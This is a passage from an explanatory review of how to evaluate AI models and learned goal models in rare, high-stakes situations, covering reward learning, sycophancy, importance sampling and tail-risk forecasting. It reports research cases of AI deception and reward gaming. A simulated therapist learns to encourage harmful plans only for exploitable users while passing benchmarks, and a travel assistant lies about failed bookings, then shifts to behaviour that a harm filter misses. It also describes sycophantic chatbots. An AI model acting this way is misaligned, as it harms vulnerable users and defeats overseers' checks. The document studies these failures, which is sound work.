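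When every user approved of encouragement, the therapist learned to give it. The researchers then made only 2% of users "gameable", meaning that these users would reward harmful answers. The therapist learned to recognise them from what it knew about them, and encouraged their harmful plans while giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. In the main version, the background notes hinted that gameable users were gullible or overdependent on the therapist, but the effect didn't depend on that particular hint.

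In the earlier examples of people's goals, everyday choices outweighed the rare decisive one because a single estimate had to fit both. The therapist could instead learn to answer gameable users one way and everyone else another, so even a weak signal from 2% of users was enough to change how it treated those users.

Standard tests didn't reveal the problem. On public benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (a tendency to flatter users or agree with them whatever the facts), the version trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as before training. Those benchmarks contain no signs that a user is gameable, so they didn't trigger the model's other behaviour.

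The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's benchmark scores, which made it look safer than it was. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings. In one, a travel assistant had learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded. With the filter in place, it stopped lying and began talking users out of making the booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

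These results concern rare people in serious situations, which are closer to decisive choices than anything in the research on best-of-N. But no real people took part, and the researchers decided what gameable users would approve of. Every conversation in the therapy setting also involved a harmful temptation, so the 2% made up a much larger share of the training data than they would of a general chatbot's traffic. The experiment shows that a model can learn to target a small group if the feedback rewards it, but not how many real users would give such feedback.

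### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a related problem with real users in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that, together, the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believed that the user ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

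Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers who talked to the model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the model on the basis of the favourable results despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

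This is good evidence that a reward signal and the tests used to check it can share a fault. Users' approval had helped to train the model, so their approval in the A/B test was not an independent check. The case is weaker evidence about rare situations, because the sycophancy seems to have been a broad change in manner that many users met. The tests missed it largely because nobody had set out to measure it. The rare and serious risk was that somebody in a crisis might act on such an answer and come to harm, and OpenAI did not estimate how often that happened. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment, so the user ratings may not have been the main cause.

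OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and would block a release over behaviour problems even if the A/B results were good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers, which seems reasonable, but one case can't show how often testers' hunches are right. We would also need to know how many harmless updates had felt slightly off to somebody.

A reward model at Meta passed its test and then caused trouble. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained it to predict when users of Meta's chatbot would mark a reply with a heart, which they did for about one message in 1,000. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the correlation between its predictions and real results was 0.95.

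None of those ten versions had been trained directly to earn hearts, but Han and colleagues then trained two that were. The one with the stronger incentive received 28% more hearts from real users than a version with no such incentive, so the reward model had again predicted the right direction. But that version's helpfulness and safety scores fell. The chatbot also began to end conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" when the researchers pushed the training too far.

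The reward model also tended to give low scores to justified refusals, since people rarely send a heart to a chatbot that has just refused a request. Most conversations don't call for a refusal, so this fault would have little effect on the average number of hearts. It matters most when somebody asks for help with something dangerous. Han and colleagues used a separate safety score to counteract it, and they advise against using hearts alone to decide whether to release a model.

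### Evidence from real conversations

Williams and colleagues had to assume that some people approve of answers that harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this by using an automated system to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The system looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. For instance, Claude confirmed some users' beliefs that others were persecuting them, and wrote every message that some users sent to a romantic partner.

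Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. The rates were much higher in conversations about relationships or how to live, topics that also involve many decisive choices.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. They also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes preferred the riskier answer.

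This supports the central assumption of the simulated experiment, that people's immediate approval can reward answers that may be bad for them. It doesn't show that a real chatbot has learned to single out vulnerable users. The researchers could usually see only the conversation, not what the person did next, so they mostly measured potential harm. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't, and some users may simply want to hand over a decision, which is not always a mistake. There was clearer evidence of harm in a few cases, where users who had sent messages written by Claude came back and said they regretted it, with replies such as "I should have listened to my own intuition".

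A test can also miss serious errors by stopping too early. In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) gave language models 450 medical cases in which somebody asks for advice about a child, an elderly parent or an animal. When the question was neutral, all but one of the models gave appropriate advice in 88% to 96% of cases, so they would have looked fairly safe on a test of single answers.

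The researchers then had a simulated caregiver say they wanted a worse treatment, and let the conversation continue for up to five exchanges. Among cases a model had at first answered well, this raised the share that ended in inappropriate advice by 10 to 51 percentage points, compared with equally long conversations in which the caregiver expressed no preference. Claude Sonnet 5 gave inappropriate advice in 7% of these cases in its first reply, 42% by the second and 70% by the fifth, compared with 19% by the fifth when the caregiver was neutral.

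The researchers wrote these 450 high-stakes situations themselves, so the results show how models behave in such conversations, not how often the conversations occur. The models' failures also had little to do with whether the user's own life was at stake. In 112 of the eldercare cases, the researchers compared a patient who asked for the worse treatment with an adult child who asked for it on the patient's behalf, and the request had a similar effect overall. When the adult child was asking, the models often didn't ask what the patient wanted.

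A language model, GPT-6 Luna, classified the advice as appropriate or inappropriate and may have made mistakes. Two medical trainees who independently reviewed 60 of the conversations also found that models switched to inappropriate advice more often when the caregiver had asked for the worse treatment.

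## Measuring errors in rare and high-stakes situations

Invented cases like those of Mishra and colleagues can show how a model fails. To judge the risk of relying on the model, a tester also needs to know how often each kind of error happens and how much harm it does.

### Weighting errors by what is at stake

One way to stop routine choices from hiding a serious error is to count each error in proportion to what depends on it. Let $w_i$ be the stakes of choice $i$, and let $e_i$ be 1 if the model predicts that choice wrongly and 0 if it predicts it correctly. The stakes-weighted error is

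$$E_w=\frac{\sum_i w_i e_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

When all choices have equal weight, the weighted error rate is the ordinary error rate. Suppose a record contains 9,999 routine choices, each with a weight of 1, and one decisive choice with a weight of 50,000.

| Model | Accuracy | Stakes-weighted error |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong only about the decisive choice | 99.99% | 83.3% |
| Wrong about 1,000 routine choices | 90% | 1.7% |

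The model that misses only the decisive choice gets almost every choice right, but the one it misses accounts for 83% of what is at stake. The other model makes a thousand times as many mistakes but would be much safer to rely on.

The weighted error is far less precise than accuracy, because it depends mostly on one choice. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, which is the number of equally weighted choices that would give a similarly precise average. Here it is about 1.4, although the record contains 10,000 choices. If the person made a mistake in her one decisive choice, even a model that represented her goals perfectly would get a very poor score.

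Weighting also doesn't help when the decisive choice is missing from the data. A random sample of 1,000 of these choices has a 90% chance of omitting it, and the first model's weighted error would then be zero. Even when the sample includes the choice, someone has to know that its weight is 50,000 and not 1.

### Showing people a policy's critical states

A learned policy often comes with estimates of each action's value, and a tester can use these to measure the stakes. Huang and colleagues did this to find critical states, where the best action is much better than an average one. They then tested whether seeing these states helped people judge a policy.

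In the main study, the researchers trained two policies to steer a simulated car past slower traffic, policy A for 10,000 rounds and policy B for 3,000. Their crash rates were similar, at one per 700 time steps for A and one per 640 for B, but B failed in a few simple situations that A could handle. The researchers recorded each policy for 10,000 time steps, took the 10% of states with the highest stakes, sorted them into ten groups and picked the most critical state from each.

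Sixty people took part. Some saw how both policies acted in these ten states, some saw how they acted in random states, and some watched a minute of each policy's driving. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in various situations. Only those who had seen critical states rated themselves significantly more likely to take control from B than from A. Their trust ratings also tended to favour A, but most of those differences were not statistically significant.

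An earlier study with 72 people used the video game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to hit a ball. Huang and colleagues made up the lists of critical states themselves to learn which faults people would notice. When a list showed the paddle moving the wrong way, people trusted the policy significantly less than when the list was correct. Their trust did not fall significantly when a list left out an important situation, in which the ball approached from above. Participants were also cautious in general, and almost half of those who saw a correct list would still have taken control in a situation like one they had just seen the policy handle well.

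These were small studies of simple games, but they suggest that people can learn more from a few high-stakes examples than from an average or a random sample. They also suggest that people are poor at noticing what is missing from a list. This is a serious weakness, because we should expect omissions when the model's own values are used to judge the stakes.

In the earlier record of 10,000 choices, the stakes-weighted error falls from 83% to 0.01% if the learned model treats the decisive choice as routine and gives it a weight of 1. The same mistake about the person's goals causes both the wrong prediction and the low weight, so a tester who inspects the most critical tenth of the choices will probably miss the decisive one.

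A tester could avoid this circularity by measuring stakes from outcomes. In *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) trained one network to predict an episode's final result from a video, and another to find the few frames that were enough for the prediction. In their illustration of a rabbit losing a race to a turtle, the critical frame shows the rabbit falling asleep. The method doesn't use any policy's values, but it needs many episodes with known results, about 2,000 for a simple maze and 21,500 for Pong. A person's life has no final score, and few people face the same decisive choice often enough to provide such data.

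Another option is to give each choice the highest stakes that any plausible account of the person's goals assigns to it. For example, a woman may work late for her career or for her family, and a job offer in a distant city would have high stakes on either account. This method would produce many false alarms, and it would still miss a choice that matters for a reason nobody has thought of.

### Comparing reward functions directly

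In a benchmark, researchers know the true reward function, so they can compare a learned one with it directly. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, explain why this can be better than observing the system's behaviour. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but a system infers that she prefers A to C and C to B. The system will go to A, as she wants. If A later becomes unavailable, it will go to C, her worst option.

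Their measure is called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first removes differences that can never change which policy is best, such as a bonus for entering a state that the system has to pay back on leaving. It then draws a sample of transitions, meaning moves from one state to another, and calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two rewards across the sample. The distance is

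$$D_{\text{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. The result depends on which transitions the tester draws, known as the coverage distribution.

To show how much this can matter, Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage. In a simulated maze, it matched the true reward everywhere except near one point on the far side of a wall, where it was higher than at the real goal. They compared it with a reward a network had learned from labelled examples.

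| Transitions used to measure the distance | Distance of the learned reward from the truth | Distance of Mirage from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| From random movement | 0.036 | 0.017 |
| From an expert's movement | 0.034 | 0.00005 |
| From a mixture of both | 0.026 | 0.397 |

A policy trained on the learned reward earned −5.5 in the maze, almost as good as the −5.2 from training on the true reward. A policy trained on Mirage earned −30.4. But two of the three measurements rated Mirage as closer to the true reward, because random movement seldom reached the point behind the wall and the expert had no reason to go there. The measurement using the mixture revealed the problem because the mixture's routes often got round the wall and then strayed from the path to the goal.

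Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits regret, but the limit also depends on coverage:

$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

Here $\lVert R\rVert_2$ measures the size of the true reward and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. $K$ is large enough that, for any transition, the probability that the best policy under either reward makes it is at most $K$ times its probability under the coverage distribution. If one of these policies goes straight to a situation that makes up 1 in 10,000 of the tester's samples, $K$ is at least 10,000. With $\lVert R\rVert_2=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the distance must then be below about 0.0000006 to guarantee a regret of less than 1. In the maze, sampling noise alone produced an estimated distance of 0.00004 to 0.00006 between the true reward and itself. If the samples never include the situation, there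 is no guarantee.

In large environments, researchers estimate EPIC from a batch of sampled transitions, as *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes, so the batch may miss a rare transition. Covering every transition can also make the comparison less reliable. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC evaluates learned rewards outside their training data, where their values can be inaccurate.

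Skalse and colleagues object that EPIC's guarantee measures regret relative to the size of the reward, when it should measure it relative to the gap between the best and worst results any policy could achieve. Their STARC distances use that gap, and they bound worst-case regret from below as well as above, so a large distance means that some policy could do badly. In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.86 for a STARC distance and 0.78 for EPIC.

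In a small environment, researchers can calculate a STARC distance exactly, including every rare state. In a large one they have to estimate it from samples, and the estimates can be poor. Skalse and colleagues compared a reward with an equivalent version of itself in a simulated reaching task, and estimated the distance as 0.90 when it was actually 0. Their estimate for the opposite reward was 1.71, and the estimates still ranked the rewards in the right order. A STARC distance also applies to only one environment at a time. If a situation is unreachable in that environment, its reward has no effect on the distance, so two rewards that count as equivalent could turn out to be very different if circumstances changed and the situation became reachable.

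All these measures require a true reward to compare with. Gleave and colleagues accept that this is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing reward models trained by different methods or on different data instead, and putting more trust in those that agree. That may be sensible for everyday behaviour, but if no record includes the decisive choice, all the models may be wrong about it in the same way.

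### Making rare failures common

A tester who knows what a failure looks like can ask how often it happens. If the true rate is $p$, the standard error of an estimate from $n$ random tests, as a fraction of $p$, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}$$

Estimating a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with a relative standard error of 10% takes about a million tests, which would include about 100 failures. By the rule of three, 30,000 tests would probably be enough to see at least one failure, but one is far too few to measure the rate.

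Importance sampling reduces the number of tests by making the rare event common and then correcting for the change. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that situation $x$ arises in normal use, and $f(x)$ the chance that the system fails there. Multiplying and dividing by another distribution $Q(x)$ leaves the failure rate unchanged:

$$p=\sum_x P(x)\,f(x)=\sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,f(x)$$

The tester can therefore draw situations from $Q$, called the proposal distribution, and count each failure as $P(x)/Q(x)$ of a failure.

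Suppose a system fails only in one kind of situation, which arises once in 5,000 uses, and that it fails in half of those cases. Its failure rate is 1 in 10,000. The tester chooses a proposal in which this situation makes up half of the tests. That is 2,500 times its normal frequency, so each failure is given a weight of 1/2,500, or 0.0004. In 300 tests, the situation comes up about 150 times and the system fails about 75 times. The estimated failure rate is $75\times0.0004/300=0.0001$, which is correct, with a standard error of 10% of the estimate. Tests drawn from normal use would need about a million runs to be as precise.

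If each situation either always or never causes a failure, the best proposal draws only failures, in proportion to how often they arise:

$$Q^*(x)=\frac{P(x)\,f(x)}{p}$$

Every failure then counts as exactly $p$, so a single test gives the right answer. Nobody can use this proposal directly, because it requires knowing every failure and the rate the tester wants to estimate. When failure is partly random, the best proposal is proportional to $P(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$.

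The same method can account for stakes, but the tester must again know each choice's weight. If the tester draws choices in proportion to these weights, the decisive choice in the record of 10,000 comes up in 83% of draws.

Importance sampling is unreliable when the proposal rarely includes some kinds of failure. If the example also has a second kind of situation, which arises on one occasion in 10,000 and always causes a failure, the true rate becomes 2 in 10,000. If the tester hasn't thought of this situation and it makes up only 1 in 100,000 of the tests, 300 tests have a 99.7% chance of missing it. The estimate will then be about half the true rate, but its standard error will still appear to be 10%. If the situation does come up once, that failure counts as ten, and the estimate jumps to about 3.3%, more than 160 times the true rate. The method is correct on average over many repetitions,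 but most testers will get an estimate that is too low.

### Accelerated driving tests and adversarial search

Engineers have used importance sampling to test automated vehicles because crashes are too rare to measure on the road. In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016) studied cars that cut in front of an automated vehicle. They used records of real drivers to model how people change lanes, then made risky lane changes more common in simulation. This let them estimate crash and injury rates around 2,000 to 20,000 times faster than ordinary testing.

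Some dangers, such as unsafe lane changes, are known in advance. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) searched for failures without such knowledge. It tested one AI agent that drove a simulated car and another that kept a simulated humanoid body standing. After roughly 300,000 episodes of training, the humanoid typically fell about once in 110,000 episodes. This was too rare to learn which starting positions were dangerous, so the researchers used records from earlier in training, when the agent fell much more often, to train a network to predict failures. They then tested the finished agent in the positions the network rated most dangerous.

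| | Simulated driving | Simulated humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Typical episodes to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Typical episodes to find a failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, importance sampling | 750 | 15,000 |

The last two rows show how many episodes it took to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time. The savings are smaller than for finding a failure, because a search can stop at the first fall, while an estimate has to account for every way of falling.

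Uesato and colleagues also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent to find the most reliable. Under random testing, 36 never fell, so the researchers could not rank them. Using importance sampling, they found a version at least three times as reliable as a random choice among those 36.

Their method assumes that the finished agent fails in similar ways to the earlier versions. If it has developed a new weakness, the network may rate the dangerous positions as safe. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the estimated failure rate will then often be too low. They argue that this is still better than random testing, which would probably find nothing. Retesting the positions that caused failures during training was less dependable. It found no failures in one humanoid agent, because the agent had learned to handle those particular positions.

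More recent work applies these ideas to more realistic vehicles. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes a test in which one nearby vehicle behaves more dangerously than usual while the rest of the traffic behaves naturally. At each moment, the tester divides the natural probability of that vehicle's action by the action's probability in the test. Multiplying these ratios over the whole drive gives the weight of any crash. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that two guided methods found rare failures in a commercial self-driving truck system where ordinary random simulation had found none.

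### Rare answers from language models

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a safe answer thousands of times and then a harmful one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five models with safety training. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each request once, always choosing the most probable next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times, choosing words at random, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

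To measure these probabilities with fewer answers, the researchers used an altered version of each model that was more likely to answer harmfully. They weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The results generally matched those from plain sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts, and it reduced the number of answers needed the most where bad answers were rarest.

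The comparison is least informative for the rarest failures. If 1 in 10,000 answers is harmful, the 10,000 plain samples would contain about one harmful answer, which makes them a very rough standard. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which plain sampling had found no harmful answers. Some of their estimates are as low as five in a trillion, which is too low to check by plain sampling.

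Small changes in wording could also greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. The researchers had another language model rewrite each request in 25 ways without trying to make it more effective. For one request to Phi-4, the probability rose from five in a trillion to 0.15%, a factor of about 300 million. A precise estimate for one wording can therefore be a very poor guide to what will happen when users phrase the request in their own words.

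A tester can also measure a tiny probability without altering the model, by splitting it into a product of larger ones. For example, if one answer in ten reaches the first of four levels of severity, and one in ten of the answers at each level reaches the next, the probability of a failure at the fourth level is 1 in 10,000. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to measure how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. At each stage, they kept the prompts that had led to the most severe answers and varied them to find prompts that led to worse answers. As few as 200 tests were enough, and the method needs no access to a model's internal workings.

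This requires a graded measure of severity, because a tester who sees only success or failure can't tell which successes came close to failing. Eshra and colleagues also generated their prompts artificially, and the probabilities varied substantially with the method they used. They advise readers to use the results to compare models under the same conditions, not to estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

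### Forecasting failures that no test has found

A company may test a model on a thousand requests before millions of people use it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict the worst case in such large-scale use from a small test in which nothing had gone wrong. They relied on the fact that safe answers can still differ in how close they came to being harmful. For each request, they calculated the probability $p$ that the model would give a particular harmful answer, and turned it into a score:

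$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$$

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that the highest scores should often follow a simple pattern. If $S(\psi)$ is the fraction of requests that score above $\psi$, then at the top end

$$\ln S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b$$

Jones and colleagues fitted this line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the riskiest of $n$ requests, they found the score that one request in $n$ should exceed. Setting $S=1/n$ gives

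$$\psi_n=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a}$$

Each tenfold increase in the number of requests raises the highest score by the same amount. In the example below, that amount is 0.5, and only the first two rows come from the test.

| Number of requests | Highest score | Probability that the riskiest request leads to the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.0 | 6.6% |
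| 100,000 (forecast) | −0.5 | 19% |

The researchers used this method on requests for help with making dangerous substances. They tested 100 to 1,000 requests to make forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast probability for the riskiest request was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

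Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can make a system look safe when it isn't. The line fitted to the ten highest scores gave an underestimate 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. This is a good reason to prefer a method that focuses on the extremes. But with only ten points to fit, the forecast can change a lot if the test includes a few different requests.

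Jones and colleagues assumed that the test and real use draw on the same kinds of prompt. Even if this is true, a small test may contain none of the most dangerous kind. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that comes up once in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably not include it, but ten billion prompts in real use would include it about a hundred times. The ten highest scores in the test would then all come from other kinds of prompt, and the line through them would show only how risk grows among those kinds.

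They found such underestimates in practice. Using real prompts that had been marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tried. In one case they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

Schwarzer and Niekum argue that if scores on common inputs reveal little about scores on rare ones, no forecast based on common inputs alone can succeed. They therefore trained models to fail more predictably. In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, but they had to train on large sets of prompts that included rare ones. They still prefer forecasting to importance sampling in some cases, because deliberately causing many severe failures can be dangerous even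 in a test.

Decisive choices are likely to cause the same problem for forecasts about a person. The ten everyday choices that a model of her goals came closest to getting wrong might all concern how she spends her evenings. Extrapolating a line through them would be of little help in predicting whether she would leave her family for a better job.

### When nobody knows the right answer

Each of these methods needs a way to recognise a failure. A simulator can detect a crash or a fall automatically. For harmful answers, Angell and colleagues had to rely on another language model as a judge, and they accept that it can make mistakes. When failures are rare, even a good judge can distort the result. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000 and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, the measured rate will be about eleven times the true rate. Neither importance sampling nor more tests would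 remove this error.

When someone makes a decisive choice, there may be no reliable way to check a prediction about what they wanted. Suppose a model predicts that a farmer would rather keep his family's land, and he sells it. A tester who treats the sale as the right answer will count the prediction as an error, even if the farmer sold by mistake and the model was right about what he wanted. If the tester had asked him beforehand, he would have been answering about an imagined sale. If he says years later that he regrets selling, he still doesn't know how his life would have gone if he had kept the land.

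Importance sampling also requires the probability of each situation in normal use. Engineers can use thousands of hours of traffic data to estimate how often drivers cut in, but there is no comparable record of how often people have to choose between keeping their home and paying for a relative's treatment. A tester can describe such a choice to a model repeatedly to find out what it predicts, but this won't show whether the prediction is right.

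A tester can measure how often two models of a person's goals disagree without knowing which is right. Suppose both models fit the person's everyday behaviour equally well, but importance sampling shows that they recommend different actions on one occasion in 10,000. If only one action is right each time, at least one model must be wrong on each of those occasions, so one of the two must be wrong on at least one occasion in 20,000. The tester can also calculate how much would be at stake on those occasions under each model, and so find the choices where knowing what the person really wants would be most valuable. Agreement between the models is much weaker evidence of accuracy than disagreement is of error, because two models fitted to the same everyday behaviour can easily share a mistake.

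## Testing a model of goals on situations that never occurred

Two models can make the same predictions about everything a person has done but different predictions about a situation she has never faced. A tester can check for such differences with a counterfactual probe, a constructed situation that is absent from the data. Importance sampling makes rare situations more common in the sample, but a probe can use one that has never happened.

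### Calling off the goal

A woman does dull work for 99 days for the sake of day 100. Suppose someone tells her on day 50 that the goal has been cancelled. The enjoyment model, in which she likes the work for itself, gives a probability of 0.01 that she stops. The goal model gives 0.95 rather than 1, because she might continue out of habit or disbelief.

If she stops, her choice is 95 times as probable under the goal model as under the enjoyment model. If she carries on, it is about 20 times as probable under the enjoyment model. A routine day is much weaker evidence. If the probability of work is 0.99 under the enjoyment model and 0.94 under the goal model, a day of work is only 1.05 times as probable under the enjoyment model.

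Those small ratios compound, though, so an observer who starts with even odds will favour the enjoyment model by about 13 to 1 after 49 days, although it is wrong. If the person being observed then stops on day 50, the odds become more than 7 to 1 in favour of the goal model. It would take about 88 routine days to cancel out that one observation.

The predictions show only that the models disagree. To find out which is right, somebody has to call off the goal, wait for it to be called off, or ask her what she would do.

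The result also depends on which explanations the tester has considered. A woman who enjoyed the work might still stop out of disappointment. If the chance of that were 20% instead of 1%, stopping would favour the goal model by less than 5 to 1. If she is studying to pass an exam, her further goal may be to become a doctor or to please her parents. She would stop in either case if the exam were cancelled, so telling the two goals apart takes a different test, such as telling her that her parents no longer mind whether she passes.

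### What a new environment can reveal

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish two reasons why behaviour doesn't identify a single reward function. Two reward functions may differ only in their units or by a constant, which never affects what anyone does. Or they may differ in substance, but the environment never forced a choice that would tell them apart. Observing behaviour in new environments can solve the second problem.

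In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps square y is too, and the agent passes through y whenever it is on the way. Rearranging the walls one way shows that y is rewarding, and rearranging them another way shows that the agent prefers y when y is at most four steps away and x is at least eleven steps away.

Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who could rearrange the world at will would need very few experiments. The experimenter first pairs up the states and lets the agent choose within each pair, as in a knockout tournament, until only the best state is left. A second tournament finds the worst. For every other state $s$, the agent then chooses between having $s$ for certain and a gamble that gives the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and the best state otherwise. If the worst is worth 0 and the best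 1, the agent is indifferent when

$$R(s) = 1-\alpha$$

The experimenter finds this value by repeatedly halving the range of possible $\alpha$. One experiment can test many states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with $\log(d/\epsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of states and $\epsilon$ is the precision. For 100 states and a precision of 0.01, about 21 experiments are enough.

The proof assumes that the agent never makes a mistake and that the experimenter sees what it would do in every state. It also assumes that the experimenter has powers over a person's life that nobody has. To learn how much a woman values living near her family, the experimenter would have to offer her a real gamble between the best and worst lives she could have.

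The researchers also tested a weaker experimenter, who could only add walls to a ten-by-ten maze. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. They measured the largest error in any square's estimated reward. With one maze, the error was above 5 even for the best maze and settings they tried. After 25 mazes drawn at random, it was 0.97, nearly the full value of a smaller reward. When they chose each maze to rule out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible, the error after 25 mazes was 0.27.

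Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, reach a similar result for agents that choose at random according to a version of the Boltzmann rule. They prove that the rewards that fit a policy $\pi$ in one environment are exactly those of the form

$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a|s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,v(s')$$

where $\lambda$ measures how random the choices are and $v$ can be any function of the state. Setting $v$ to zero and $\lambda$ to 1 gives the trivial reward, $\log\pi(a|s)$. But if the observer sees the same reward at work in two environments that differ enough, or under two discount factors, only one reward usually fits both, apart from an added constant.

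The student who can start work or take a course first shows why. With a discount factor of 0.96, her choices imply that the course route is worth 9.6. If the course is worth $c$ to her and the job after it $j$, then $c+0.96j=9.6$, which is one equation with two unknowns. Now suppose that only half the students on the course get the job and the rest get nothing. If her choices show that the route is now worth 4.8, then

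$$c+0.48j=4.8$$

and the two equations together give $j=10$ and $c=0$. The bizarre alternative, in which the course costs her 960 and the job is worth 1,010, would have made the route worth −475.

Two environments that barely differ are much less useful. Compare the true reward with one in which the course lowers her reward by 1 and the job is worth about 11.04. The values these two rewards give the route differ by 0.5 when half the students get the job, but by only 0.01 when 99% get it, and an observer would then need at least 2,500 times as many choices to tell the rewards apart. Cao and colleagues warn that errors in estimating the policy can matter a lot in such cases. Their result also requires the reward to stay the same in both environments, and a student might want a job more or less once she knows it is hard to get.

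### How few questions could be enough

A teacher who already knows a reward can work out the smallest set of examples that would convey it. A learner has to pick questions without knowing the answers, so it needs at least as many questions as there are examples in that set. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found an efficient way to approximate that set.

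Showing the best action in some state rules out every reward under which another action would have been better. Many examples rule out the same rewards, so the algorithm first discards the redundant constraints. It then repeatedly picks the example that covers the most remaining constraints, until it has covered them all.

In random nine-by-nine grids, this took about 17 examples on average, and a learner who saw them chose a wrong action in only 0.7% of states. An earlier method added examples until the volume of the set of remaining rewards stopped shrinking. It stopped after five to eight examples, and the learner chose a wrong action in 19% to 31% of states. One reason is that a set can have zero volume and still contain many different rewards, just as a flat surface has no volume but contains many points.

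Adding everyday examples can't always make up for a missing decisive one. If a woman who cares more about her career and one who cares more about her family would act differently in only one situation, any set of examples that can tell them apart has to include that situation.

Brown and Niekum used their benchmark to compare ways of choosing questions in 100 random grids. Asking about the state where the learner was least sure of the best action ended up no better than asking at random. Asking about the state where the learner's current choice could lose the most, measured as the 95th percentile of losses across the rewards that were still plausible, worked better and came close to the benchmark. This is good evidence for choosing questions by the size of the possible loss, though only for small grids with error-free answers. The examples also show only how to act in the grid they come from,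 so a learner who has seen them all may still be wrong about a different one.

### Treating a stated goal as evidence

People sometimes state a goal directly, but usually with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks about lava, so her reward doesn't penalise it. A robot that follows this reward literally may drive into lava.

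Their method treats the reward Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants in the environments she was thinking of. It assumes that she was more likely to write a reward $\tilde r$ if it leads to good results there:

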